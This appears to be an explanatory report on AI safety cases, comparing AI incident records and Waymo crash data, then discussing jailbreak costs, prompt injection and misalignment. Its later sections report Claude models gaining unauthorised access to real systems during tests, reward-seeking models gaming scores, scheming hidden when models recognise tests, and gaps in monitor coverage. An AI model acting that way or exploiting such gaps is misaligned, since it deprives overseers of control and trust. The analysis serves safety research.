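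Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that investigators list any system factors in an agent incident, such as training and design, and any contextual factors, such as a malicious web page, because each may point to a different remedy. Not all contextual factors are external hazards, however. They include giving an agent more tools than it needs, which is a choice its developer or user makes.

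### Why the counts are not rates

Press coverage strongly affects which incidents enter the records. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, describes AIID as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, and notes that reported incidents rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. Increased use of AI, greater press interest and more work by the editors could each have contributed to the rise. Atherton (2026) writes that the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 included a cluster from Kosovo and several involving autonomous vehicles. Editors added some of the 148 while working through older reports, so a jump in the count does not necessarily reflect recent events.

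Changes in the shares are equally hard to interpret. According to MIT, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share that people caused intentionally rose every year. The first share can fall even if AI systems become no more reliable. If there were 100 reliability failures every year while reported scams rose from 50 to 300, the reliability share would fall from 67 to 25 per cent. The share of bird strikes that cause damage was misleading for the same reason.

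A single prolific contributor can also skew the proportions. In the part of the agent registry that covers actions by generative AI, 24 per cent of the 336 records involve real harm. That share rises to 31 per cent without the 75 records from one security researcher's website, and to 40 per cent without the ten largest sources.

No incident record includes a count of how often people used the systems, so Kumar and colleagues warn against using theirs to estimate failure rates. They also show that differences in where records come from can distort comparisons between types of system. Among the same 336 records, 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 8 per cent of those about simple assistants, but most of the assistant records describe weaknesses that researchers reported before any known harm. When Kumar and colleagues give each group in the whole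 registry the same mix of sources, the shares are 45 per cent for fully autonomous agents and 42 per cent for assistants.

Incident records often omit root causes because only the developer could find them. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases usually lack an agent's written reasoning and browsing history, which might show why it acted as it did. Even the developer may be unsure of the cause. OpenAI could say only that several changes to GPT-4o's training that each looked beneficial might together have made it flatter people. In the agent registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show whether a safeguard worked.

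Incident records presumably make internal faults look rarer than they are, because some failures are never noticed and so never recorded. About half of Paul and Nandy's incidents were silent, meaning the system kept producing plausible but wrong results while passing its routine checks. Operators took 4.2 days on average to detect these, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The Taiwanese scam, with 20,000 victims, and a wrongful arrest, with one, each count as one incident. Kumar and colleagues publish their counting rules. They merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates, and they count a campaign as one record however many people it affects. This prevents double counting but hides how often a hazard occurs, a number that a safety case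 needs.

The records are still useful, because one well-documented case can prove that a kind of failure happens. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. Every test involves an attacker, but 92 of the incidents in the registry had none, and 87 of those caused real harm. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would not test for failures like the Replit deletion.

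### What an AI record would need

The bird-strike database has reporting biases, but its fields allow an analyst to separate the parts of the risk. An analyst can tell from the species whether a fence would have helped, and from the height whether the airport could have done anything. Because people also report strikes that do no damage, the analyst can estimate vulnerability, and can use traffic figures to convert the number of strikes into a rate. An AI incident record would need an equivalent of each of these.

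| Strike database | Counterpart for AI | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Species | The trigger, such as a hostile user, an outage, an unusual input or none | Separating external hazards from internal faults |
| Height | Where the trigger entered, such as a prompt, a web page or a supplier's model | Identifying who could have acted |
| Aircraft and engine type | Model version, tools and permissions | Finding the weakness |
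| Damage, including none | Harm, including attempts that safeguards stopped | Estimating vulnerability and severity |
| Aircraft movements | Number of conversations or tasks in the same period | Calculating rates |

Cases that caused no harm would be the hardest to collect. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, and the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents mainly when harm has occurred. Developers already use automated filters that block harmful requests, so they could count many failed attempts. Publishing the totals would reveal far less about users than publishing their conversations. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep detailed logs and make them available to investigators on request.

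A strike report has no field for whether a hazard was removable, and an AI incident record may not need one either. Whether a hazard can be removed depends on who is trying to remove it and when, so a judgement recorded in 2026 could be wrong by 2028. It would be more useful to record what the developer changed after the incident, what the change cost and whether the same failure happened again. An analyst could then judge removability from that evidence and revise the judgement when a new fix appeared.

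## Which outside hazards do AI systems face, and how far can engineering reduce them?

Self-driving cars face careless drivers, stray animals, floods and power cuts. Language models receive requests from people who want help with weapons, and agents that read email or web pages encounter instructions that strangers have planted there. Developers have little control over how often most of these hazards arise, but much more over how vulnerable their systems are to them. Some developers have reduced this vulnerability far more than others facing the same hazard.

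### Driverless cars among human drivers

The best measurements come from self-driving cars, because US regulators require companies to report crashes and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, also publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about 180, or 82 per cent fewer. They had three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers.

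Waymo has an interest in good results, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reached a similar figure. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes per mile. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally call the police, Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there were few crashes, Waymo did slightly worse than people.

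Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so they do not show that its cars are safer than a careful driver. Waymo's figures for human drivers also exclude freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. Without mileage data, a company that is driving more can appear to be driving less safely. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

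Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its totals do not show how many were caused by other road users. The breakdown of injury crashes by type gives some indication.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 | 93% |
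| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The expected figures count the vehicles involved, and usually only one driver causes a crash between two cars. A car that never caused a crash, but was as easy to hit as any other, would therefore be in about half as many. Waymo's reduction in front-to-rear crashes is 48 per cent, which is roughly what we would expect if its cars almost never ran into the vehicle ahead but other drivers ran into them from behind as often as they hit any other car. On this reading, other drivers caused most of the 88 front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

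The airbag figures fit this explanation. Front airbags go off mainly in a car that hits something head-on. When a Waymo crash set off an airbag in any vehicle, one went off in the Waymo car about one time in six, compared with about two in three for human drivers' cars.

At intersections, the reduction is far more than half. Waymo's cars could not achieve that by avoiding their own mistakes alone, so they must also be avoiding most of the crashes that other drivers would have caused. They may brake in time when another driver runs a red light. They may also take routes with easier junctions, which would lower the demand rate rather than the vulnerability. A car waiting in traffic can do much less about a driver who approaches too fast from behind.

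All this is inferred from totals, and a robotaxi that brakes sharply for no good reason can be partly at fault when it is hit. The insurers' association NAMIC still wants credible data on causation, frequency and severity, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026).

### Hazards that arise with nothing broken

A car can cause a crash while every part works as designed. Older car safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a short circuit. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functions that work as specified but are not good enough for the situation.

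The standard describes such a failure in two parts. A triggering condition is something in the situation, such as low sun or a flooded road. A functional insufficiency is a limit of the design, such as software that misclassifies still water as dry tarmac. Engineers cannot prevent rain, but they can improve the software's detection of standing water, and the operator can suspend the service when forecasters issue a flood warning.

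ISO 21448 also sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers deal with the known hazardous situations by improving the design or narrowing the operational design domain, and they look for unknown ones with simulations and road tests. These tests can't find every hazardous situation, so the developer eventually has to argue that the remaining ones are rare enough to accept.

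Some outside hazards turn up only on public roads. In October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed a cat that, according to the company, had darted under the car as it was pulling away. Waymo cannot keep cats off the street, but once engineers know that an animal may be under a stationary car, they can look for a way to detect it.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, applies to vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case instead of a fixed set of tests. Its long lists of hazards and common mistakes reduce the chance that developers overlook a hazard. For many of the listed items, the developer must show how the safety case deals with the item or explain why it does not apply.

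UL 4600 also calls for developers to choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption after release. If developers assume in a safety case that dark traffic signals are rare and scattered, for example, they can check this against the fleet's records. Neither standard sets a single acceptable accident rate, so a developer who follows both may still have to defend the remaining risk.

### A power cut and a closed lane

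On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but made so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for a response and added to the traffic jams. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled signals.

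Suppose, for illustration, that one dark signal in 20 prompts a request and that each request takes a minute to answer. Seven thousand dark signals then produce 350 requests. Spread over a year, that is about one a day, which one person could handle between other tasks. Over five hours it is 70 an hour, but one person can answer only 60, so a backlog builds up. The yearly average is the same in both cases, so a safety case that used only the average would miss the overload.

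The confirmation check was a safeguard, and it worked well for one car at a time. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. The commentary suggests treating the fleet as part of a broader system, not each car as independent. If the system boundary is drawn around one car, the other stranded robotaxis are an external hazard, even though the same company runs them.

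Within three days, Waymo had promised a fleet-wide software update, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, thinks this is not enough and argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. He has a good point, because an earthquake could cut the power, overload the phone network and block roads at once, and a faster confirmation system would solve only part of that problem.

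Roadworks have proved harder for Waymo than dark traffic signals. In June 2026, it recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (2026)). The June remedy evidently left part of the problem unsolved. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and, separately, had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026)).

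Days before the November recalls, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (2026). Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or an injury related to the closed lanes. The department could not eliminate roadworks or change the software, so it ended the robotaxis' exposure to roadworks on freeways.

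### Hostile users and the price of a jailbreak

Anyone who offers a capable language model to the public will receive some requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Developers train the model to refuse these requests. They also filter its inputs and outputs and monitor its reasoning before it answers. Hostile users look for jailbreaks that get past all of these safeguards.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers at FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, compared four companies' safeguards by running the same automated attacks on four leading models under the same conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as reusable attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. They then estimated what finding one would cost an attacker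 with the same tools.

| Model, July 2026 | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58, or $24 for cyber attacks alone |

FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models and none for the two stronger ones. All four models faced the same attacker, so the difference must come from the models and the safeguards around them. Every weakness belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defended against. xAI could not have claimed in July 2026 that the risk from jailbreaks costing $58 was irreducible, because two competitors had already made jailbreaks much more expensive.

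The result for the stronger models is a lower limit, because FAR.AI tested only a representative set of attacks. Those attacks did not break the models, but others might. The estimates also assume an attacker who makes little effort, and on some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. $14,000 is a lot of money for a teenager, but a government or a well-funded terrorist group could easily pay it. These safeguards therefore reduce the number of people who could succeed, but not to zero.

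The comparison shows that a capable model does not automatically have strong safeguards. F5, a security company that sells protection for AI systems, found the same with a different test, ranking the Chinese model GLM-5.2 fourth of 31 on capability but 24th on security. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defending models against people determined to misuse them, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* (2026).

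Refusing every request that mentions a virus would stop many attackers, but it would make the model far less useful to doctors. Developers can partly avoid this tradeoff. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Developers can also vary the safeguards by customer. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a model released in two forms in September 2026. The form for general use has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. If a developer gives the less restricted form only to people it has vetted, fewer hostile users will have access to it.

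### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page, and the agent follows them as though its user had given them. In a demonstration OpenAI published in December 2025, a user asked an agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

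Security specialists solved a similar problem in databases, where attackers used to type commands into boxes meant for names and addresses. Programmers now send the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a language model has no such separation. He explains that the model receives its instructions and the material to be processed as one run of text, and only predicts what comes next.

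He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that the people who own the risk should treat it as a residual risk. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also describes the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to online scams. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

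Models have become much harder to hijack since December 2025. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan that gives the attacker 15 attempts, the success rate was 5.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against its successor, Opus 5. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. Those scenarios are not a random sample of real attacks, because an attacker can choose something the testers left out. Even a random sample of that size with no successful attacks would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent.

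Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic released in February 2026 for attacks on an earlier Claude model operating a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1 per cent had succeeded by then. If each attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded well before the 200th attempt. More than a fifth still had not, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. The average therefore hides tasks that an attacker can almost always hijack.

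OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections, and calls it highly effective against the models and scenarios it was trained on. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The Sol version of GPT-5.6 fails on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. It fails on 3.77 per cent of attacks hidden in material the agent reads, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The lower figure comes from the attacker the model was trained against, so it is not a good guide to how often other attackers would succeed.

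*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Thousands of successful attacks may be largely the same attack in different words. This resembles Young's two-button machine, where pressing the wrong button a million times gives no new information.

Designers can also limit what a hijacked agent can do. David C recommends ordinary software controls outside the model, and passes on the rule that an agent processing someone's material should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email then could not send a resignation letter, however persuasive the email was.

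Such limits can be very effective, though they can also make agents somewhat less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested Multi-CaMeL, a design for groups of agents that pass work to one another. According to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026), no attack succeeded on one benchmark, and on another the agents' average task success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards on each agent separately.

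The official statements give good reason to think that, as of 2026, nobody can build a language model that never confuses data with instructions. "Irreducible" describes this confusion, but not every kind of harm that can follow from it. If a company's agent emptied a customer's bank account, the company could not use the statements as an excuse if the agent had no need for access to the account.

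### Services that stop working

An agent usually depends on other companies' services, such as a search engine, a payment system and the cloud provider that runs the model. If it needs five services, each is available 99.9 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated, all five will be available about 99.5 per cent of the time, so outages will affect about one task in 200. The agent's developer can reduce this risk by choosing better suppliers but cannot eliminate it.

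When an outside service fails, the harm depends on what the agent does next. An agent that orders a payment and receives no reply may pay twice if it tries again, or leave the payment unmade if it gives up. Programmers solved this long ago by giving each payment a unique number, so the bank can recognize and ignore a repeat. An agent that cannot reach its search engine may answer from memory without saying so, which is harder to notice. The developer can prevent this by making the agent report the failure and stop.

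A backup model from another company is little help if both models run in the same data centre and it loses power, just as a flood can disable both pumps. Waymo's confirmation checks had a related problem, because demand for them rose sharply just when the city's traffic signals failed.

A service can also become malicious, and a supplier's reliability figures do not protect against this. In April 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs showed that a tool presented as a source of random facts could make an assistant send a user's WhatsApp messages to a stranger (SmarterArticles, *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*, 2026). The user did not have to approve the malicious tool, because it misused another tool that the user already trusted.

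### How attackers differ from birds

Safety engineers developed most of their methods for unintentional hazards, such as geese flying into aircraft engines. ISO 21448 leaves out cyber attacks and deliberate abuse, which other standards cover. Attackers, by contrast, search for weaknesses and share what they find. Some of the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's comparison used components that anyone could find on public forums in about fifteen minutes.

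Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an attack that one person discovers can work for everyone until the developer fixes the weakness. Vulnerability can therefore rise suddenly without any change to the system. If a jailbreak takes 10,000 attempts to find, a safety case might put the model's vulnerability at one in 10,000, but after somebody publishes the jailbreak, the next person needs only one attempt.

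Attackers also choose their targets. For example, 1,000 people might want help with an attack and have access to four models, two that always refuse and two that can be made to help. Anyone who is refused can try another model, so if nobody gives up, all 1,000 eventually get help. If a developer fixes one of the weak models, that model helps fewer attackers, but they all go to the remaining weak model and the total harm does not change. FAR.AI concludes that overall security depends heavily on the weakest available model. By contrast, when one airline strengthens its engines, bird strikes on other airlines do not increase.

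In practice some attackers do give up, and searching for a successful attack takes time and leaves traces. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a company that logs failed attempts may notice one early. The developer can then close the account or call the police, but these responses don't work against natural hazards such as geese. Stronger defences can thus lower the demand rate as well as the vulnerability, and a reputation for weak defences can raise the demand rate.

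Past rates of attack are a poor guide to future ones because they can change quickly. The security company Check Point detected roughly five times as many planted instructions in May 2026 as in March, according to SmarterArticles, and by May they approached 1 per cent of the prompts it observed. Part of the rise may come from better detection, and Check Point sells protection against such attacks. Severe clear-air turbulence over the North Atlantic, by contrast, took four decades to increase by half. An airline can therefore revise its estimate every few years, while an AI developer may need to do so every few weeks.

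A period without attacks can also be misleading. An agent may have escaped attack last year because it had nothing worth stealing, which changes once it gets access to a bank account. A developer can estimate what an attack would cost, what the attacker would gain and who could afford it, instead of extrapolating from last year's figures. FAR.AI's dollar figures help because they measure the defence directly, regardless of how many people attacked.

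### Must a language model make mistakes?

Language models would make some errors even without attackers or outages. They sometimes hallucinate, or state falsehoods confidently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proved that a certain kind of model must hallucinate at or above some minimum rate. Developers could cite this result to argue that such errors belong in the residual risk, so it matters what conditions the proof assumes.

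The proof concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. It compares two tasks, producing an answer and judging whether a given answer is valid. For the judging task, half the answers are valid ones and half are errors chosen at random. The model can act as judge if we count an answer as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that

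error rate in producing answers ≥ 2 × error rate in judging them − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − calibration gap

The calibration gap measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the actual frequencies in text like its training data. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misjudges 10 per cent of answers to such questions and its calibration gap is close to zero, it will give false birthdays at least 19 per cent of the time.

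Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a stranger's birthday the way it can work out the plural of a word it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning comes from a statistical method that Alan Turing devised. If many facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that do not appear at all.

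The result assumes that the model is well calibrated, which training to predict text encourages, and that the facts have no pattern to learn. It also assumes that the training data contain no errors. This last assumption lowers the minimum, because real data contain errors that a model can repeat.

A system can avoid the minimum hallucination rate by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The proof does not apply to this system because it says "I don't know" far more often than the writers of its training text did, so it is not calibrated in the required sense. Further training can also make a language model abstain more often, so the theorem does not show that finished products must hallucinate.

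Finished products still guess when unsure, and Kalai and colleagues blame how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's average score. A model that guesses a birthday, for example, has a one in 365 chance of a point. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the deduction is three points. A model that is 60 per cent sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90 per cent sure would gain 0.6.

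A medical assistant that abstains from every difficult question by saying "I don't know" makes no false statements but leaves patients without help, just as an airline that grounds its aircraft avoids bird strikes but carries no passengers. A safety case should therefore report how often the system abstains alongside how often it errs, because a developer can lower either rate by raising the other.

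The minimum applies only to a model answering from memory. A model with a search tool can look up the birthday and so makes fewer errors of its own, but it relies on a service that can fail and reads pages that strangers have written.

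## Is misalignment a removable fault or part of the residual risk?

Misalignment, a model's pursuit of goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend, looks like a removable fault because it starts inside the system. Developers choose the data, rewards and tests that shape a model, and the model can misbehave without an external hazard such as a storm or a hostile user. However, nobody has shown how to remove misalignment completely, and companies still have to decide whether to release models that may have it.

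### Three positions

The most optimistic position is that misalignment is an engineering fault that better training can remove. If training causes a fault, different training should be able to prevent it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes an experiment that supports this view. Anthropic deliberately trained an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward, the score a model receives in training. The model then tried to raise its score by almost any means, even in kinds of task it had not been trained on. It still behaved well when nothing in the task suggested that it would be graded.

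If a developer can produce a fault through a training choice, it can look for similar choices and undo them. Anthropic already uses a model to check its training tasks for any that reward seeking power or resources. In April 2026, it saw an achievable path to significant improvement on the failures it knew about. Feakins and colleagues would start before training, when managers could weigh the risks of a design that performs better but has reasoning that is harder to read. Neither group expects such work to remove every fault.

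A more cautious position is that developers can reduce misalignment but some will always escape detection, so a safety case must allow for it. The best argument for this is how long real failures have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, dating from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In a letter to the company, US Representative Casar's office pointed out that Anthropic had not begun looking until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

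The most pessimistic position is that nobody can bound misalignment with present knowledge, so a budget figure for it means nothing. On this view, any such figure depends on an assumption nobody can check separately. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* illustrates this with a proof by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Their system considers many theories of how the world works, and rejects an action if the most cautious of the plausible theories gives harm too high a probability. They prove that this estimate is very probably no lower than the true probability of harm, but the guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers. To check that, one would already have to know that the system understands the world well enough to be safe.

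That example does not show that a bound is impossible, because it concerns a single proof and its critic thinks mathematicians could in principle close the gaps. But estimates of misalignment have the same weakness. A failure rate measured in tests is a guide to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both.

### How Anthropic counts misalignment

Developers handle the problem differently. Google DeepMind argued that the models it had tested were unable to scheme. OpenAI's guidelines concentrate on safeguards during training. Anthropic tries to assess the risk that remains, and its estimate has risen from "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) to "low" in its *Risk Report* of August 2026.

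The August report covers models up to 15 July 2026, including Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. Its section on misalignment considers only catastrophic harm through eight routes, such as undermining safety research, escaping from the company's computers or interfering with government decisions. The section does not cover honest mistakes or sloppy code.

Anthropic calls misalignment "known" if there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it affects a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, Anthropic breaks the risk down as follows:

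risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Would safeguards limit a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

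The argument for tolerating known misalignment is that it has so far been narrow. Anthropic says that when its models broke into real systems, they were still trying to solve the exercise they had been given. This is somewhat reassuring about the models' aims, but a model with a narrow aim can still do a great deal of damage.

Anthropic judges unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" by combining four weaker judgements. Its alignment tests and its experience with earlier models each support a judgement of "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of the training the company actually used each support "somewhat unlikely".

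Weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they do not all fail together. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of being misaligned, and each of four checks would miss a misaligned model one time in four. If the misses are independent, all four checks would miss a misaligned model one time in 256, and four clean results would lower the chance of misalignment to about one in 2,300. If there is also a one in 20 chance that a misaligned model could hide from all four checks at once, the same results would lower the chance of misalignment only to about one in 170, which is nearly 14 times higher.

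Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to misbehave without leaving evidence. It bases this on the models being poor at disguising their actions and at complicated reasoning they do not write down. thezvi agrees that the claim is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests, and that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

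The claim about context-dependent misalignment is weaker still, because it relies mostly on past experience. thezvi objects that the misalignment might appear only when the model is confident that nobody is testing it. If so, the company's tests would miss the fault no matter how many it ran.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument:

- Its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
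- Capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Models may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

All four are gaps in knowledge that research could narrow, which makes the uncertainty epistemic rather than a matter of chance.

### Where the argument uses words and where it uses numbers

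Anthropic states its main claims in words, and thezvi knows of no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium". thezvi would be inclined to choose "medium". Anthropic thinks its arguments probably still support "very low", but it chose "low" because of what it later called "increased uncertainty" after the recent incidents. thezvi finds "very low" inconsistent with another of Anthropic's ratings. Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a hidden flaw that somebody plants in the training data, as low, and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts.

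Without numbers, nobody can multiply the three terms in Anthropic's formula or compare the result with a limit. Readers can see that the wording of the estimate moved up one step, but they can't tell how much the new incidents should have changed it.

Most of the numbers Anthropic does give are about monitoring. It argues that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe and that its monitors would probably catch at least one. One monitor checks all outputs from the most common agent tools. Another checks both sides of a quarter of the coding exchanges in which the model might do something consequential. For some other internal traffic, the share checked is only 0.2 per cent.

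The argument depends heavily on how much of the traffic a monitor reads. If a model made ten harmful attempts and a monitor read a random quarter of the traffic, the monitor would have a 94 per cent chance of reading at least one. If it read only 0.2 per cent of the traffic, the chance would be 2 per cent. An attempt that the monitor reads may still go uncaught. Anthropic filters the alarms before people see them. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real ones. Staff then review about 50 cases a week. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could predict some of the gaps in monitoring, so its attempts might not be spread at random.

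The incidents do not give the missing probability, because neither available figure is a rate for ordinary use. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The two sets of tests differed in their models, tasks and internet access, and investigators may have counted different things as incidents. A safety case that used either figure without stating its conditions could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

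Outside review has not yet filled this gap. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but not the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

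### Why a lower score may not mean less scheming

The optimists' best-known figure comes from the 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research described earlier, in which measured scheming fell from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers also found that the models' written reasoning often mentioned being tested, and that this awareness made covert behaviour less frequent. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

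In an invented example, a model recognises none of 1,000 tests before training and schemes in 100 of them. After training, it recognises 950 of the tests and behaves well in all of those, but schemes in five of the 50 it does not recognise. The measured rate of scheming has fallen from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent, yet the model still schemes 10 per cent of the time when it sees no sign of a test.

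The training might also have worked. If the true rate had fallen to 2 per cent and the model recognised three-quarters of the tests, the measured rate would again be 0.5 per cent. To tell from the score whether the model is five times better or no better at all, the developer has to know how often it recognises a test.

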